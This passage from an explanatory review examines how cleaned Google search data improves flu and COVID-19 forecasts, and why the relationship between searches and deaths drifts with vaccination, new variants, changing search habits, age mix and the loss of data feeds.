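1. **Combine rare queries.** The team grouped queries whose volumes rise and fall together, then asked Google for the combined volume of each group. Google applies its threshold to the total, so the searches count before it hides them. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had 96%, 63% and 86% zeros. The combined query had 40%. Adding up the three downloaded series would have left 60%.
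2. **Smooth the series.** The team replaced noisy values $x_t$ with a smooth curve $f_t$ that minimises

$$\sum_t (x_t-f_t)^2+\lambda\int (f_t'')^2\,dt$$

3. **Remove long-term trends.** They subtracted slow rises and falls, which may reflect new vocabulary or changes at Google.

In the second step, the first term of the formula keeps the curve close to the data, the second term penalises sharp bends, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The team fitted the curve only to a window of past values, so that the model used no future data.

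The team dropped two-thirds of the 28,580 series during cleaning, mostly because they contained almost nothing but zeros. It kept 814 as they were and combined another 8,841 into 341 groups.

The team then forecast US flu hospital admissions one week ahead, from October 2022 to April 2024. It compared a model that used only past admissions with versions that added search data. The team reported mean squared errors, and the table shows their square roots (RMSE) for comparison with the results above.

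| Search data added | Change in national RMSE | Change in state RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | +24% | +10% |
| Combined | −29% | −5% |
| Combined and smoothed | −33% | −11% |
| Combined, smoothed and detrended | −35% | −13% |

Cleaned search data improved the forecasts, but raw data made them worse. Combining queries accounted for most of the improvement nationally. In the states, where samples are smaller, smoothing mattered about as much as combining queries. The cleaned data helped in 88% of the states, while the raw data helped in only four locations.

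The state result is more secure than the national one, which comes from a test covering 80 weeks and two flu seasons. One statistical test found no significant difference between the national errors with and without searches, and a second found a barely significant difference (p = 0.044). Raw search data also doesn't harm forecasts in every period. Lightly filtered search data improved Ma and Yang's death forecasts in 2020–22, when COVID-19 searches were far more common.

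It is unclear how well the method would work for COVID-19 deaths. The team could estimate long-term trends from flu searches going back to 2004, but searches for "loss of smell" before 2020 did not cover any comparable epidemics. Combining queries should still help in small states, because it addresses Google's threshold for reporting searches, which applies whatever the disease.

### When infections become less deadly

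Clean data would not keep the relationship between searches and deaths constant. Suppose that there are $I$ infections in a week, that a share $s$ of infected people search for a symptom, and that a share $f$ die. There are then $sI$ searches and, some weeks later, $fI$ deaths. A model that predicts deaths from searches learns the ratio

$$\frac{\text{deaths}}{\text{searches}} = \frac{fI}{sI} = \frac{f}{s}$$

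The number of infections cancels out, so the model can follow a wave of any size, but it goes wrong if either share changes. In the invented example below, the model is fitted to predict 0.25 deaths per search.

| Situation | Infections | Searches | Deaths | Forecast by the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wave | 100,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Vaccination halves deaths per infection | 100,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 500 |
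| Infected people become half as likely to search | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| A new variant halves both | 100,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |

After vaccination, the model predicts twice as many deaths as occur. Refitting it on the latest 56 days corrects this only gradually, as lower death counts replace the older ones. If infections stay constant and searches are the only predictor, the forecast falls from 500 deaths to 438 after two weeks of lower counts, 375 after four and the correct 250 after eight. The lower counts start about three weeks after vaccination takes effect, so the full correction takes about 11 weeks.

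The model takes even longer to adjust if vaccination follows a large wave. Suppose the training data contain four weeks with 4,000 searches and 1,000 deaths each, followed by four quiet weeks with 1,000 searches and 125 deaths each. The correct ratio is now 0.125 deaths per search, but the model estimates 0.243 because regression squares its errors, which gives the busy weeks more weight. Even though half its data come from after the change, the model would predict almost twice as many deaths as occur, causing a serious false alarm if a new wave began.

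Vaccination took months, so the ratio would have changed gradually rather than halving overnight. Ma and Yang's full model also uses recent deaths, which start to fall as soon as infections become less deadly. This may be one reason past deaths and cases steadied their search-based forecasts in the winters of 2020–21 and 2021–22. Recent deaths help less with forecasts four weeks ahead, where searches were most useful.

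### Omicron and the sense of smell

The last row of the table, in which both shares halve, may match what happened with the Omicron variant. The virus can enter a cell by fusing with its surface, which requires an enzyme such as TMPRSS2, or through small compartments inside the cell called endosomes. The virus can use both routes in the cells that line the nose. The supporting cells next to the smell neurons carry many of the receptors the virus attaches to, and the virus multiplies in these cells.

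Toomre and colleagues explain that Omicron's mutations made it less able to use TMPRSS2 and better at multiplying in the upper airways. This fits the milder lung disease and lower death rates observed with Omicron, and patients also reported smell loss less often. Toomre and colleagues therefore suggest that the rate of smell loss in a population might indicate how readily a variant infects lung cells. If so, a milder variant would lead to fewer searches about smell loss and fewer deaths per infection, so predictions based on those searches would partly reflect the lower death rate.

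They present this as a hypothesis and do not test the mechanism. Their evidence is that the association with deaths persisted through the first Omicron wave, though the uncertainty about Google's 2022 data described above applies here. Immunity could also break the pattern if vaccination protects the lungs more than the nose, because deaths would then fall faster than searches.

When Mesquita and colleagues divided the US epidemic into seven phases by dominant variant, searches for "loss of smell" and "loss of taste" became much less useful for estimating *cases* after early 2022, while general queries such as "covid cases" kept their value. This second finding seems to contradict the hypothesis but may support it. If smell loss became rarer among infected people, each case would produce fewer of these searches, but they could still track deaths because deaths per infection had fallen too.

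The link may also have weakened because by 2022 most people had heard of the symptom and had less reason to look it up, and because case counts had become less reliable.

### New habits and new words

Home testing made searches for test sites less useful for predicting deaths, because people who had a kit had less reason to look for a site. As rapid tests at home replaced laboratory tests, official case counts, against which modellers judge searches, also missed more infections. Symptom searches might add more to a death forecast when cases are poorly counted, though none of the studies above tests this.

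People also change the words they search for. Rovetta noted a growing use of "covid" during 2020. If the share of people looking for a test who type "coronavirus test" drops from 60% to 20%, that query falls by two-thirds even if demand for tests stays the same. Ma and Yang treat differently worded queries as separate predictors because people prefer different phrases. This lets the weights shift from one phrase to another, but their list was fixed in 2020 and can't include newer phrases. Google Trends also offers "topics", which avoid part of the problem by grouping all spellings and languages of a term.

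Mesquita and colleagues looked for queries that remain reliable despite such changes. Their latest study, published in October 2026, groups queries in the same way as their work on Spain. They reasoned that a pandemic increases both illness and worry, so it should reveal which queries track illness and which track worry.

For flu, they again used the 2009 pandemic to sort 42 US queries into groups, then estimated cases in later seasons. The most useful group, of nine queries, explained 90% to 97% of the variation in cases in the six test periods, while random sets of nine explained 56% to 81% on average. It did better than the full list in four periods, equally well in one and worse in one. The lasso was about as accurate, but it chose different queries in different seasons, which makes it harder to know which ones to rely on in future.

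The gains for COVID-19 were smaller. The team sorted 68 queries and trained 142 overlapping models, each on 12 weeks of US data, with recent cases as additional predictors. The best group of queries again did better than the full list, but accuracy depended heavily on the dates chosen. Some models explained more than 60% of the variation in cases, while others did no better than always guessing the average, or did worse. Errors also rose when the first Omicron variant, BA.1, took over in the winter of 2021–22. Mesquita and colleagues warn that high accuracy in earlier work may depend on such arbitrary choices.

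The team tested only the flu queries on a later period. It sorted the COVID-19 queries using data from March 2020 to May 2023, the same period in which it tested them. Both tests estimated cases, not deaths. Flu symptoms are much the same every winter, but the typical symptoms of COVID-19 changed within two years.

### Who is missing from the searches?

Searches cover some groups much better than others, which makes predictions less accurate when infections shift between people who search a lot and people who rarely do. A constant gap does little harm within one country. If half the population is offline, for example, a model fitted to that country's data assigns more deaths to each search.

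Age matters most. The CDC estimates that an infection was 180 times as likely to kill someone aged 65 or over as someone aged 18 to 49. The table applies the CDC's estimates to two hypothetical waves of 100,000 infections, assuming 2% of the younger group and 0.5% of the older group search for a symptom.

| | Wave A | Wave B |
|---|---|---|
| Infections at ages 18–49 | 95,000 | 85,000 |
| Infections at ages 65 and over | 5,000 | 15,000 |
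| Searches | 1,925 | 1,775 |
| Deaths | 498 | 1,393 |

Wave B has 8% fewer searches but almost three times as many deaths. Google Trends does not break searches down by age, so a forecaster cannot see the age shift in the search data. Case counts by age would show it, at least where older people get tested.

Search data can also miss people who search in a minority language. *The evolution of the COVID-19 pandemic through the lens of google searches* covers 221 countries and 34 search terms, but it uses only the language with the most search activity in each country. An outbreak in a linguistic minority could therefore cause deaths with hardly any rise in the measured searches.

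Access to the internet and to Google also varies between countries. Myburgh cites figures showing that about 63% of the world's population was online in 2022. Google's share of searches that June was 87% in the United States, 76% in Japan, 70% in South Korea and under 4% in China. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* gives digital literacy and culture as further reasons for caution when comparing countries. Djorno and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaning method cannot fully repair poor data from places where few people are online. Those places may also have the weakest death registration, so they might benefit most from search data even though it would be hardest to use there.

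### What data can researchers still get?

The symptom dataset that much of this research relied on may no longer be available for live forecasts. CMU Delphi lists its version as inactive, with no updates after 16 November 2025. An older copy of its documentation described updates about twice a week. Delphi does not say whether Google stopped publishing the data or Delphi stopped collecting them. Researchers can still use the historical data.

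CMU Delphi's *Google Health Trends* records the loss of an earlier Google feed. Its daily estimates of COVID-related searches ended on 8 March 2021, when Google dropped support for that access. Google did not close Health Trends to everyone, since Myburgh was still using it in 2022. In 2019, Google also closed Google Correlate, which researchers had used to find queries that rose and fell with a disease. Without it, replacing queries that stop working is harder.

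Anyone can still download figures going back to 2004 from the Google Trends website, and many researchers automate this with unofficial software. In July 2025 Google introduced an official interface, the Google Trends API (Google, 2025), which it still described in August 2026 as an alpha test for a limited number of accepted applicants. The API's values keep a consistent scale, so a forecaster can add the latest week without downloading the whole series again.

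However, the interface provides only the latest five years of data. In December 2026, that window begins in December 2021, when Omicron was taking over. A researcher relying on it could not re-estimate Ma and Yang's lags from spring 2020 or compare Omicron with any earlier wave.
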